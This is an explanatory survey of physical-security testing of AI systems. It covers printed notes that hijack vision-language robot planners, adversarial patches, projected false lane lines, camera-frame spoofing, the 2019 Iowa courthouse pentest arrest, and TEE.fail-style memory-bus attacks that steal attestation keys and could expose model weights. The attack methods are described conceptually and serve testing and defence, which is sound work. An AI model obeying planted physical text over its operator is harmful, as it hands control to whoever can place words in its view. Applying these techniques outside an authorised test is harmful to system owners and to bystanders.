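# Physical-security testing of AI systems: attacks by people through physical access

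## What counts as a physical-security test of an AI system

In a physical-security test of an AI system, a tester plays an attacker who acts on the system through matter, energy or their own presence. The tester might open the computer that runs the model, change what a camera sees, or cut off the power. They do this to learn whether a person who can get that close can make the system fail or misbehave, or extract secret information from it. The systems tested include self-driving cars, warehouse robots and racks of processors in data centres. A digital intrusion test, by contrast, is an authorised attempt to break into a system through its networks, software or accounts.

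It is not always obvious whether a test counts as a physical-security test. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues laid printed notes on a table beneath a robot arm, among plastic fruit and coloured baskets. Some of the notes posed as operator orders or safety notices. The researchers photographed the table from above and gave each photograph to a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and responds with text, such as a plan), along with an operator's command such as putting a fruit in the blue basket. On two of the three models tested, the plan followed the note instead of the operator in more than a quarter of trials. The researchers scored the written plans, so the arm never moved.

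It is unclear whether this counts as a security test and, if so, which kind. Nobody touched the robot or broke into its network, and the only thing introduced was a sheet of paper with words on it. Samarakoon and colleagues call the attack "physical in delivery but linguistic in mechanism". A network tester could reasonably claim it as a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a model's input and the model acts on it as an instruction. But the attacker also needed physical access to put the paper on a table.

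### Three conditions

Neither of the two published definitions compared below covers physical-security tests for AI systems as a whole, so anyone who wants a definition has to assemble one. Three conditions largely determine whether a test qualifies, and the support for them comes from different sources.

**The test simulates a hostile person.** *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots run by large AI models, uses "security" to mean protection against intentional adversaries. Its term "safety" also covers failures from honest misperception or unstable control. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of the same field, uses "attack" only for adversarial settings and "risk" for both adversarial and non-adversarial ones. Simulating an adversary requires a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants,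 knows and can reach, and what resources they have. A red team, a group authorised to act as the attacker, often carries out the simulated attack.

Threat models in this literature tend to describe what an attacker knows better than what the attacker can physically reach. Gong and colleagues classify access as none, black-box, gray-box or white-box, according to how much the attacker can learn about the target's inner workings. This scale does not record physical access. A cleaner who knows nothing about the model may be alone with the machine every night, while someone with a full copy of the model may live on another continent. Liu and colleagues do add physical proximity as a separate dimension, arguing that printed prompts, patches and optical signals depend on conditions at the site.

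**The step under test needs matter, energy or presence, at the system or in its surroundings.** The criterion applies to a step because real attacks usually combine physical and non-physical steps. It also keeps the outcome from deciding the classification. Malicious commands sent to a car over the mobile network may cause a crash, but the attacker needed nothing physical to cause it. Liu and colleagues similarly classify an attack by the first boundary the attacker compromises, and Gong and colleagues assign each study to the layer where the risk enters rather than where the consequence appears.

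**A physical-security test of an AI system should be scored by what happens to the AI system.** If a tester breaks in but gets no further than a corridor, the result is about the building. The *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, supports this way of scoring. Its "Impact" heading covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in or destroy AI systems and data, and its "Exfiltration" heading covers the theft of AI artifacts. The most valuable of these artifacts is often the model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

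Tests usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reached the stated goal. Samarakoon and colleagues counted an attempt as successful when the item and basket in the model's plan matched what the note's writer intended. This rightly excludes the robot's other mistakes, since a model that is merely confused has not followed the note.

What the rate measures depends on how far down the chain someone looks. Liu and colleagues separate a planning-layer rate (P-ASR) from an execution-layer rate (E-ASR) over *N* test tasks:

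- P-ASR = tasks whose plan meets the attacker's goal ÷ *N*
- E-ASR = tasks whose final physical state meets the attacker's goal ÷ *N*

Suppose that 40 out of 100 plans do what the attacker wants, but the arm completes only 10 of them because the others require it to reach too far or run into a collision limit. P-ASR is then 40% and E-ASR is 10%, and the ratio of E-ASR to P-ASR roughly measures how often the arm can carry out a plan that serves the attacker. The note experiment measures only P-ASR. It is still a physical-security test, even though it stops before anything moves, because it meets all three conditions: the notes stand in for ones a hostile person would write, the paper has to be in the camera's view, and the score is based on the AI system's plan.

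### Malice and accident

People most often want to drop the condition about a hostile person, and they have a decent argument. Mud on a lens can blind a camera as well as an attacker's paint can. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots, drones and self-driving vehicles, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure in LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers have traditionally put random faults under safety and deliberate acts under security (the Chinese word *anquan* covers both), but Feng and colleagues prefer one definition, under which a machine should stay controllable and recoverable whether it faces a fault, an attack or odd surroundings. This seems right for someone designing an emergency stop, since the brakes should work whatever caused the false reading.

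Treating accidental and deliberate causes alike works less well for someone designing a test, because a saboteur adapts when the owner fits a wiper to clear dirt off the lens. If a camera misreads one frame in a million over a year of driving, the operator can use that rate to estimate roughly what weather and wear will do. The rate is of almost no use for predicting what happens when a person has worked out how to produce the bad frame on demand and will look for a different one after the manufacturer fixes it. In CAPEC, its catalogue of attack patterns, MITRE notes that layers of locks, card readers and alarms in buildings make it hard for random breaches to go unnoticed but are less effective against deliberate, carefully planned break-ins.

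A test can therefore simulate malice and still leave out its most troublesome feature, which is that attackers adapt. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences against the same twenty notes they had used before the defences existed, and they leave optimised versions of the attacks to future work. Their defence results hold for an attacker who does not change the wording after the first failure. That probably describes a casual prankster quite well, but a determined adversary would read the paper and reword the notes to get past the defences.

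Accidents are still useful evidence of what an attack could do. If glare makes a camera miss a pedestrian, someone with a lamp may be able to cause the same failure deliberately. Liu and colleagues handle this overlap by recording the adversary, the point of entry and the physical consequence separately. An obstacle missed naturally and one missed because of a planted pattern then have the same consequence but different causes.

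### Three routes to the system

*Hardware access* means that the attacker can touch, open or attach something to the machine that runs the AI model. The attacker usually wants the model's weights, the data passing through the machine, or control over what it computes. To prevent this, manufacturers use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. They combine it with attestation, a signed statement by the hardware that it is genuine and runs the expected software. To test these features, testers give an attacker the machine and check whether the attacker can extract the protected data or produce a false attestation.

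*Manipulated surroundings* means that the attacker changes what the system's sensors receive without touching the system. The printed note is one example. It is a physical prompt injection, which is readable text placed in a camera's view that an AI model obeys as an instruction. Other examples are the adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a vision model misread a scene, and the presentation attack, in which someone shows a biometric sensor a fake such as a mask or photograph. MITRE's *Physical Countermeasures*, an ATLAS entry on what attackers acquire or make beforehand, lists patterns on stickers and T-shirts, disguises and decoys, along with laser pointers and light bulbs for degrading the sensors.

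These attacks look similar but exploit different failures. Liu and colleagues distinguish them by whether the sensor was right. With a printed note, the camera and text recognition work correctly, but the system treats words on a table as an operator's instructions. A patch or a laser corrupts the observation itself. A sharper camera does not help against the note, and probably does not help against a well-made patch. The system needs rules about whose instructions count to resist the note, and perception that is harder to fool to resist the patch. An attacker may also prepare a patch on one model and try it on another whose workings are unknown. This is called a transfer attack, and it matters because outsiders can seldom practise on the target model.

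*Obstruction, damage or removal* means that the attacker blocks, breaks or takes the system or something it depends on, such as its power, cooling or network cable. This requires no understanding of AI. Holding a blank board in front of a camera is obstruction, but it becomes manipulation of the surroundings if the board has a pattern on it that makes the model detect an empty road.

Getting into the building is a means to two of these ends, hardware access and damage or theft, and a weak candidate for a category of its own. Building access is easily confused with hardware access, and MITRE uses "physical security" for both. In CAPEC the term means access to buildings and rooms, while in CWE, MITRE's companion list of weaknesses, it typically means access to hardware components, so MITRE does not map one to the other. A locked server room can still contain an unprotected server. Manipulating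 a system's surroundings often requires no entry, since a road sign, for example, stands on a public road.

### Two published definitions

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a security flaw from its characteristics. One is the attack vector, meaning where the attacker has to be. *Attack Vector*, by CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of security flaws, lists four values: Network, Adjacent, Local and Physical. A flaw counts as Physical if the attacker has to "physically touch or manipulate the vulnerable system", briefly or persistently. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1* has the same wording for version 4. Version 4.0 is the current major version and dates from 1 November 2023, according to *NVD CVSS v4.0 Official Support*, a notice from NIST, the American standards institute.

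The standard's example of brief physical contact is the evil maid attack, named for a scenario in which a guest leaves a laptop in a hotel room. Someone with a few minutes alone tampers with it, and the guest later types a password into the compromised machine. A robot's controller or a server in a shared rack can be attacked the same way. In two earlier versions of the standard that CERT/CC lists, physical contact had no separate value, and the value Local covered both attackers who could touch the machine and those who only had a login on it.

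Touch is a sensible criterion for computers without cameras, but it excludes the attack on the robot arm, because the person with the note touched a table, not the robot. Stretching "manipulate the vulnerable system" to include everything in the camera's view would make even a billboard across the street count as part of the robot. The scoring logic also fits AI systems unevenly. CVSS gives a flaw a higher value the more remote the attacker can be, on the assumption that more people can reach a device over a network than in person. That assumption holds for a server behind two locked doors but is much weaker for a delivery robot on a pavement, which any passer-by can reach.

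By contrast, ATLAS technique AML.T0041, described in MITRE's *Physical Environment Access*, concerns models that interact with data from the real world. An adversary can influence such a model "through access to wherever the data is being collected", and can change the data there to carry out modified versions of attacks first designed for digital access. The adversary does not need contact with the machine, so the note, the sticker on a road sign and the laser pointer all fit this description.

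AML.T0041 leaves out attacks on the machine itself, because someone who opens a server or takes its drives has not interfered with data collection. A language model in a data centre may have no camera or microphone, and so no surroundings in the sense of AML.T0041, yet its weights sit on equipment that a person can carry. Other parts of MITRE's ATLAS do cover attacks on hardware. The *Hardware* entry covers attackers who disrupt or manipulate the hardware supply chain, and the Impact heading includes destruction.

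The CVSS value largely covers hardware access, and the ATLAS technique largely covers manipulated surroundings. Neither covers a person who cuts the power line two streets away from a data centre, because that person has not touched the system or altered its data.

### Boundary cases

| Case | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malware on a USB stick | In part | Reaching the port and plugging in the stick takes presence, so that step is hardware access. What the malware does afterwards is a digital matter. |
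| Bluetooth hijack | No | The attacker has to be within radio range but gets in through communications software. CVSS names Bluetooth under Adjacent, not Physical. |
| False GPS signals | Yes, as manipulated surroundings | A transmitter changes what a sensor receives, and the receiver reports a wrong position without any break-in. |
| Printed instructions | Yes, as manipulated surroundings | Somebody has to put the text where the camera will see it. |
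| Stolen laptop holding weights | Yes, as removal | The thief carries off the machine and a copy of the model with it. Without the weights, or some other part of an AI system, it is ordinary theft. |
| Patch pasted into an image file | No | The pattern never exists as an object and never passes through a camera. |
| Missile strike on a data centre | A physical attack, but not a test | It damages what the system depends on, but nobody is simulating anything. It belongs with the records of real incidents. |

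The distinction between Bluetooth and GPS attacks is the most likely to be disputed, since both attackers use a radio near the target. An attack on a GPS receiver counts as physical because the receiver is a sensor that measures where the vehicle is. Feng and colleagues accordingly list satellite-navigation receivers with cameras, radar and LiDAR in the physical layer of a self-driving car. Hijacking a Bluetooth link does not count, because the link carries commands and data, and the hijacker succeeds when the software accepts a message it should have refused. The distinction is thin, because a GPS receiver also decodes a message. Jamming a Bluetooth link with noise does count, because it is a form of obstruction.

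An attack using a USB stick is easier to classify if its steps are considered separately. CVSS has a separate value, Local, for an attacker who works at the keyboard or console, or who tricks a legitimate user into opening a malicious file. A tester who slips into a laboratory and plugs in a stick has tested the doors and ports. If an employee finds the stick in the car park and plugs it in, the tester has mostly tested the employee's behaviour. Neither result shows whether the malware would have got past the system's software defences, so a report that gives one success rate for the whole chain leaves the owner unsure what to fix.

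Researchers can easily run thousands of tests with patches pasted into image files, but unless someone simulates them, these tests leave out the conditions a printed patch has to survive, such as changes of angle, distance and lighting, partial occlusion, the robot's own motion and the camera's automatic exposure. Liu and colleagues put physical and digital patches on the same attack surface because both corrupt the raw observation. That is reasonable for mapping where attacks enter, but it hides this difference in testing. They judge that real-world validation of sensor attacks is still weaker than digital evaluation, even though perception and sensors appear in 29 of the 58 attack records in their survey. They recommend testing first in simulators, then in experiments that carry digital perturbations over into real sensing, and then on a real robot acting on what it perceives. The experiment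 with notes on the table used a real camera, so it is closer to real-world conditions than a test with a pasted patch, but not as close as a test on a moving robot.

### The other "physical security"

A physical-security test, in the sense used here, starts with a person attacking the AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), an influential early report on how people might use AI to do harm, uses "physical security" differently. It divides its subject into digital, physical and political security, and its physical chapter deals with "AI-related risks in the broad area of physical harm". The leading examples are attacks with drones and autonomous weapons. In that chapter, AI is mostly the attacker's tool, and people and infrastructure are what needs protecting.

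The two meanings partly overlap. Brundage and colleagues include attacks that subvert machines under computer control, such as making an autonomous vehicle crash. Such a crash could fit either meaning, because somebody attacks the car's AI and the car then injures people. In their summary, they also class adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err, under digital security, although an attacker can print such an input and stick it on a wall.

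## How physical tests differ from digital intrusion tests

Suppose a warehouse owner has robots that carry bins between shelves. Each robot has a camera, an onboard computer that runs a vision model, and a Wi-Fi link to a server that assigns jobs. The model uses the lines on the floor to determine where the robot should steer. The owner pays for two tests. One tester uses a laptop to try to gain access to a robot through the network. The other stands in the aisle and tries to make a robot leave its lane by changing what is on the floor.

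The closest published experiment, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026), used a much smaller machine, a wheeled research robot that follows a track by camera at 1 to 2 metres per second. The researchers ran most of the attacks inside the robot's own software, but for one they used a projector to cast false lane lines onto the track. They ran each attack 10 times, with 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. The main measure was how far the steering value moved from its normal average.

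| Attack | Where the attacker acts | Steering deviation | Change in processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the model's output | Software, after the model | 0.72 | +2.1% |
| Altering pixels, in repeated small steps, to mislead the model | Software, just before the model | 0.42 | +3,360% |
| Projecting false lane lines | The track | 0.27 | −6.5% |

The software attacks moved the steering more, but Nguyen and colleagues assume the attacker already has complete knowledge of the model and full access to the robot's internal network. The 0.72 therefore doesn't account for the work of gaining either. An attacker with a projector doesn't need that access, only a place to set it up and a good idea of where the robot will be.

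The warehouse owner would find the same imbalance. The laptop tester has to get past passwords and whatever separates the office Wi-Fi from the robots, while the tester in the aisle has to get through the warehouse door, as employees and delivery drivers do every day. After that, nothing protects the camera's input, because the camera is supposed to look at the floor.

### Compromised resources and violated objectives

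A tester working from a laptop has a clear sign of success, such as control of an account or access to a restricted file. A tester who stands in an aisle and causes a robot to hit a shelf has not broken into a computer. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that both may have penetrated the system. It defines penetration as getting a system's learned models to behave in a way that defeats one of the system's operational objectives, by a method that is feasible under an explicit threat model. Taking over a computing resource is one of several ways to do this.

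The procedure starts from the objective and works backwards. The owner first states a testable objective, such as the robot keeping its wheels inside the lane and stopping for people ("the robot should be safe" is too vague). The tester then works out which behaviour protects that objective, where an attacker could influence that behaviour, and what will count as failure. A run without any attack shows that the robot normally meets the objective. The report must connect what the attacker did to what the robot did and to the objective that failed, and state the number of trials and the conditions.

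This standard is fairly strict. An error that no attacker caused is a quality problem. If an attacker shifts the behaviour without defeating a stated objective, the finding is only a "behavioral susceptibility". The projector result probably belongs in that category, since a change in steering doesn't necessarily take the vehicle out of its lane. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work on attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but could still fail to affect a complete driving system.

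The argument removes the distinction between physical and digital tests from the scoring, which is useful because the owner can now compare the two results. It is less clear that it removes the distinction elsewhere. The threat model still has to state what the attacker can reach, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues list a physical adversary, who can alter signs, lighting or sound, as a separate class. The definition therefore covers both kinds of test, but they still differ in everything that follows from having to be in the aisle.

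Read literally, the definition also leaves out the theft of model weights, because it requires AI behaviour that the attacker induced. A thief who copies the robot's weights and leaves it running has not changed its behaviour. Allahbakhsh and colleagues say that their definition still covers conventional compromises, including stolen data, and an owner would surely want to count the theft. The form therefore has to keep the older question, whether the attacker obtained something, alongside the new one. The paper is also a proposal with one worked example, an assistant that plays down a serious security alert after reading planted text, and it reports no trials.

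### Changing the picture or changing the answer

Much research on fooling vision models assumes an attacker who alters the image after the camera has taken it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, argues that defenders should mostly ignore this attacker. Altering pixels inside a system requires access to the data stream, which ordinary information security should prevent. The more powerful methods also require the exact model. The textbook points out that anyone with both "might as well just change the prediction directly". It favors work on defenses against stickers and printed patterns, because attackers can usually reach objects in the street.

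This seems right for an attacker who has taken over the whole machine, and the table above supports it. Overwriting the output moved the steering further than altering the pixels did and took almost no computation. The pixel attack slowed the robot's processing, cutting its frame rate by 68.5%, which an operator might well notice.

The argument fails when an attacker can change the images a system receives but can't directly control its decisions. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes a tool that sits between a vehicle's camera and its driver-assistance computer and swaps in frames showing a stop sign, but can't dictate what the computer concludes from them. The researchers estimated the vehicle's response by running an object detector on the frames, so they did not show a car braking. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes a hardware version of this attack.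 The standard link between an image sensor and the main processor has no encryption or authentication, so a malicious component on that link can feed in fake video. Someone alone with the warehouse robot for a few minutes might be able to do this without being able to command its motors.

It also fails when the attacker controls the image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives the example of a spammer who alters an image file to get it past a spam detector. The spammer can change any pixel but cannot directly change the detector's verdict. The textbook considers people who attack a service through their own queries, but objects that they only make their own results less accurate, when a wrong result on their own image is what a spammer wants.

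A third exception is an attacker who has to fool people as well. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) assumes an attacker with unauthorised access to a small computer near the camera, or to its video stream. The attacker edits only the parts of each frame that contain the target object, to keep the video realistic. If the attacker deleted the detector's output instead, a guard watching the screen would still see the intruder.

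### Tries, repeats and copies

A tester who can query a model but not look inside it can estimate how each pixel affects the result by nudging pixels one at a time. If *L* is the score the attacker wants to change, *x* the image, *h* a small step and *eᵢ* a change to value *i* alone, the estimate for that value is

(*L*(*x* + *h eᵢ*) − *L*(*x*)) ÷ *h*

A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, so one full estimate takes 120,001 queries. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that no public service would allow that many in a manageable time, and the method needs the model's confidence scores as well as its final label. Other methods need fewer queries, but all of them are much harder for the tester in the aisle than for a digital tester. If each query took a 13-second run, like those on the research robot, one full estimate would take about 18 days of non-stop driving, and the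 tester would see only where the robot went, not the confidence scores.

Physical attackers therefore have good reason to practise away from the target. *GhostImage* (2020) assumes an attacker who may own the same type of camera as the target and use it to learn how projected light turns into pixels. *GRAPHITE* (2020), a framework for generating physical attacks automatically, is designed to work when the attacker learns only the final label from the target model. The warehouse owner should consider this when setting the rules, because a tester who gets five attempts on the live robot and no rehearsal will probably do worse than a patient attacker who has bought a similar camera.

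Digital tests are easier to repeat exactly than physical ones. A tester working from a laptop can restore the same software, send the same message and usually see the same result, although Allahbakhsh and colleagues point out that an AI system's outputs can still vary with sampling settings, memory and context. In a warehouse aisle, conditions are never exactly the same from one run to the next. Nguyen and colleagues kept the lighting within 5%, cleaned the track, and added runs with no attack and runs with a sham attack. Even so, the effects of the attacks looked different in dim light, and above 3 metres per second they were hard to distinguish from the robot's normal wobble. Conditions in a warehouse with skylights vary far more than they did in that laboratory. Ten runs can show that an effect exists, but they give only a rough idea of how often it would happen.

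A successful network attack can also spread faster than a physical one. If the flaw is in the job server, one exploit may reach every robot in the building, and perhaps every customer with the same software, while a projector covers only one stretch of floor. A pattern taped to the floor works on every robot that passes until somebody peels it off, but a person has to go to each site to put it there. The design of a physical attack can be reused because anyone can reprint a pattern, and *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) showed a phone app misreading images prepared without access to the app's model. The design may still need adjusting, since Nguyen and colleagues tried two small robots and found that differences between the cameras changed which attack settings worked best.

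### Why a simulated sticker is not a physical test

Pasting an attack pattern into stored images is easier than testing it physically, but the pasted pattern never passes through a camera. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) notes that turning an object into a digital image may destroy fine detail, so some physical attacks need bigger and coarser patterns. A fine pattern that fools the model in a stored image may therefore fail when it is photographed.

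*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) simulates stickers on digital images of stop signs and acknowledges that this gives the attacker somewhat more power than a real one would have. That makes simulation reasonable for testing a defence, because a defence that withstands the stronger attacker should withstand the weaker one. However, a successful simulated sticker does not establish that a printed one would succeed. A simulator also includes only the effects that somebody programmed into it, so it might miss the glare of ceiling lights on a glossy sticker, which could either spoil the attack or help it.

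Readers cannot tell from the word "physical" alone which kind of test took place. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, includes a table of attacks on camera-based perception and labels 14 of them physical. The table's data column lists real-world data for four of the 14 and image collections, web data or simulators for the other ten. Some of those ten may also have had a physical trial, which a column for datasets would not show.

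### People near the test

A digital intrusion tester can work on a copy of a mobile robot with its wheels off the ground. A physical tester usually needs the robot to move, and a moving robot can hit the tester or a passing worker. A digital tester who sends steering commands to a live robot creates the same danger, because the hazard comes more from the powered wheels than from the method of attack. Keeping people out of the area reduces the risk, but it also removes the people the robot is supposed to stop for. A dummy can stand in for them, though this makes the test less realistic.

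Some physical tests need human participants, for instance when researchers put a patterned shirt on a volunteer and check whether a detector still detects a person. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) reviewed seven papers on caps, clothing, patches and eyewear meant to defeat person detection or face recognition. Six gave the number of people in the physical trial: 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 and 10. Four gave no information about who those people were. Where this was unclear, the reviewers wrote to the papers' authors, who had often tested on themselves, friends or colleagues.

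None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or formal ethical approval, and only one discussed possible harm to participants. In that study, the researchers pointed infrared lights at people's faces and explained that they had kept the number of volunteers low because of the medical risk. This precaution was reasonable, but so small a sample is weak support for any general claim about faces.

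The small samples matter because height, build, skin and the way someone wears a shirt could all change the result, and a test on one or two people can't show whether they do. They also matter outside the laboratory, because advocates had approached several of the reviewers about using such techniques in high-risk situations, where a cap that works for its inventor but fails for the next wearer could get that person identified. Albert and colleagues covered work up to 2020 and paid particular attention to papers with wide press coverage, so their seven papers are not a random sample even of that period. Establishing whether practice has improved since then would require a similar count of recent papers.

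### What permission has to cover

A network test mainly needs signed permission from whoever owns the computers. A physical test can also involve a landlord, neighbouring tenants, employees who happen to be in view, and police who answer an alarm. A case from Iowa shows how this can go wrong. It didn't involve AI, but anyone who tests a warehouse at night could run into the same problem.

In September 2019 Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, of the security firm Coalfire Labs, entered the Dallas County Courthouse at night on a job for the Iowa Judicial Branch, the state's court system. The most detailed account is their own *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). It draws on police video and sworn testimony, but they wrote it to win a lawsuit against the county and its sheriff. By their account, the Judicial Branch had agreed in writing to lockpicking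 and night-time entry, had given them a letter to show to the police, and specifically did not want local police to know in advance.

The two testers set off the alarm on purpose, waited for deputies to arrive, and gave them the letter authorizing the test. A sergeant called one of the officials who had signed it, and a deputy told the testers they could leave. Then the sheriff arrived, said the building belonged to the county, not the courts, and ordered their arrest. They spent about 20 hours in jail, and their bonds rose from $5,000 to $50,000 each.

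The first charges were burglary and possession of burglar's tools. By November prosecutors were pursuing a lesser charge of trespass, but Dark Reading's *Coalfire CEO Wants Criminal Charges Against His Employees Dropped* (2019) reported that this did not satisfy the testers' employer. The criminal case ended without a conviction in early 2020. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) attributed the affair to a miscommunication between the court system and local police. The defendants in the testers' civil suit agreed on 21 January 2026 to pay $600,000 to settle it, as the testers' lawyer Diaz (2026) announced in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*, which relays an Ars Technica report, describes the claims as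 wrongful arrest and defamation.

De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, say that the settlement confirms their work was authorised. The settlement may vindicate them in practice, but a payment to end a lawsuit does not decide whether a court system can authorise a break-in at a building that a county claims as its own. The client should have resolved that question before the test. The written scope was not perfectly clear either. The joint statement says that the contract authorised physical testing at five locations, while the court filing says that the rules limited physical attacks to three. Both include the Dallas County Courthouse, so the discrepancy did not cause the arrest, but a deputy with only a letter to go on at one in the morning cannot resolve that kind of discrepancy.

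Testers may keep a test secret from the police so that officers respond as they normally would. Telling one senior officer in confidence might have kept most of that benefit and kept the testers out of jail. A test of the warehouse robot needs further permission, because a letter that allows someone into the warehouse does not obviously allow them to steer a loaded robot towards a shelf. Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that the authorisation should name the behaviours a tester may challenge and state whether the tester may manipulate sensors or simulate hostile conditions.

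### Repairing what the tests find

If a digital intrusion tester finds a flaw in the robots' job server, the supplier can often patch it and send the patch to the whole fleet. The tester then repeats the attack to check that the patch blocks it. When a false lane line on the floor misleads a robot, there is no faulty code to patch. The owner might add a second kind of sensor, slow the robot when its sensors disagree, or retrain the model, and will probably need to do more than one of these.

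Retraining takes a lot of computation and may not give lasting protection. In adversarial training, the developer searches for the most damaging change to each training image and then teaches the model to cope with it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says each batch takes *T* + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training, where *T* is the number of search steps, so ten steps take eleven times as much. The resulting protection often fails against attacks that were not in the training. The textbook also describes researchers who re-examined nine newly published defences in 2018 and reported that seven did not work. Those attacks were on digital images, and a defence against projected lines might work better or worse. Either way, attackers adapt, so the retest needs to use a new pattern.

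### The case against separate tests

Some people would object to hiring separate testers for physical and digital intrusion, because real attackers do not care which budget covers a weakness. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), written by people who had evaluated the security of deployed systems, reports that attackers have methods other than crafted inputs. Li and colleagues describe how a weakness in perception can lead to flawed reasoning, unsafe plans and dangerous actions.

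When digital and physical tests are done separately, the digital tester tends to assume that nobody hostile is in the building, and the physical tester tends to ignore the electronics. Both can therefore miss an attack in which a cleaner fits a device to the robot's camera cable and later controls it by radio. Both testers could report no problems even though the robot is still easy to hijack.

This is a good objection to dividing the scope in two. Allahbakhsh and colleagues make a related one when they argue that AI red teaming and penetration testing should not remain separate. However, they mean the divide between testing behaviour and testing infrastructure, which a single team could close without doing any physical testing. The objection is weaker against keeping separate methods and records. The step with the camera cable needs someone's permission to open the robot, and the step in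 which the robot moves needs repeated runs and a clear aisle, while the radio link step needs none of these.

Physical and digital tests would probably work better under one agreed scope, with at least one scenario that runs from getting through the door to changing the robot's behaviour, and a separate result for each step. The Iowa contract already covered both, with lockpicking alongside external, internal and application testing.

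## Laboratory tests on the hardware that runs the model

An attacker with hardware access may want the model's weights, the machine's signing keys, control over what the model does, or the users' data, which might include everything people type into a chatbot. A signing key lets an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. A well-placed error in the calculation can make the model give wrong answers while everything else seems to work.

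The strongest recent results concern signing keys. A company that rents servers may rely on these keys to decide whether to send its model weights to a particular machine, so an attacker who steals a key may also be able to steal the weights.

### Memory encryption and attestation

A server's processor keeps most of its working data on separate memory modules that plug into the circuit board, and anyone who attaches a device to that connection can record the data passing through it. In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts data before sending it to memory and decrypts it after reading it back, so the data is readable only inside the chip.

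For attestation, the machine produces a report on the software it has loaded and the state of its security updates, and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip should be able to use. The chip's manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The customer checks the signature, the certificate and the report, and only then sends the weights or the data. Anyone else who obtains the key can sign a false report for an unprotected machine.

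Intel sells two versions for servers. SGX protects parts of programs, and TDX protects whole virtual machines (the simulated computers that cloud customers rent). AMD's SEV-SNP also protects whole virtual machines. Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends this protection to GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation in large AI models.

### How encrypted memory leaks

The memory encryption in current Intel and AMD servers is deterministic. As Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains, the processor combines the data with its physical address in memory, so the ciphertext is

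*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *P*)

where *K* is the key, *a* the address and *P* the data. While the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program stores a thousand yes-or-no answers, one after another, at the same address. An eavesdropper can't decrypt them, but sees only two different ciphertexts. If they learn one answer, they know which ciphertext means "yes" and can read all the others. This also works with more than two possible values, as long as there are few enough for the eavesdropper to build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to values.

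This method probably doesn't work well on model weights directly, because a block of memory holding several weights has a huge number of possible values. But a program's intermediate results may be more predictable. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights through ciphertext leaks.

Intel's original SGX, for personal computers, didn't have this weakness. It added a value *n* that changed on every write, giving *C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *n*, *P*), so repeated data didn't produce repeated ciphertext. But it protected only a few hundred megabytes, and servers need to protect up to a terabyte. Intel has since discontinued that version, partly because of its effect on performance, and no software update can add the feature to existing server chips.

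### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers mainly from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack on servers with DDR5, the current generation of server memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe how they placed a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. They built the setup for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand equipment, while earlier researchers had put the cost at around $170,000. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that one version fits in a 17-inch briefcase and the attack takes about three minutes.

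On Intel machines, the researchers recovered a key from a single signing operation. The signing calculation repeatedly looks up values in a small table, and the researchers could recognise each value by its ciphertext. The key belonged to a machine whose attestation status was "UpToDate", meaning that its owner had installed all the required security updates. This key vouches for the machine's ordinary attestation keys, so the researchers could create attestation keys of their own and sign reports for any computer, including one with no Intel processor.

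On AMD, the researchers instead took signing keys from ordinary cryptographic software running inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's newest processors have a feature that stops the host's software from reading the ciphertext, but it doesn't stop someone from reading it off the memory connection. Unmitigated Risk credits TEE.fail with extracting attestation keys from AMD as well, but Chuang and colleagues report extracting them only from Intel.

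The attack also requires control of the operating system's kernel, the core software that manages the machine. The researchers used this control to put the data they wanted where the interposer could read it, and to decide when the protected program ran. The server's operator already controls the kernel. A technician who brought in the device would need an accomplice or an earlier break-in over the network, so the full attack would combine physical and digital steps. Quoting the price of the device as the price of the attack is therefore misleading unless the attacker is the operator.

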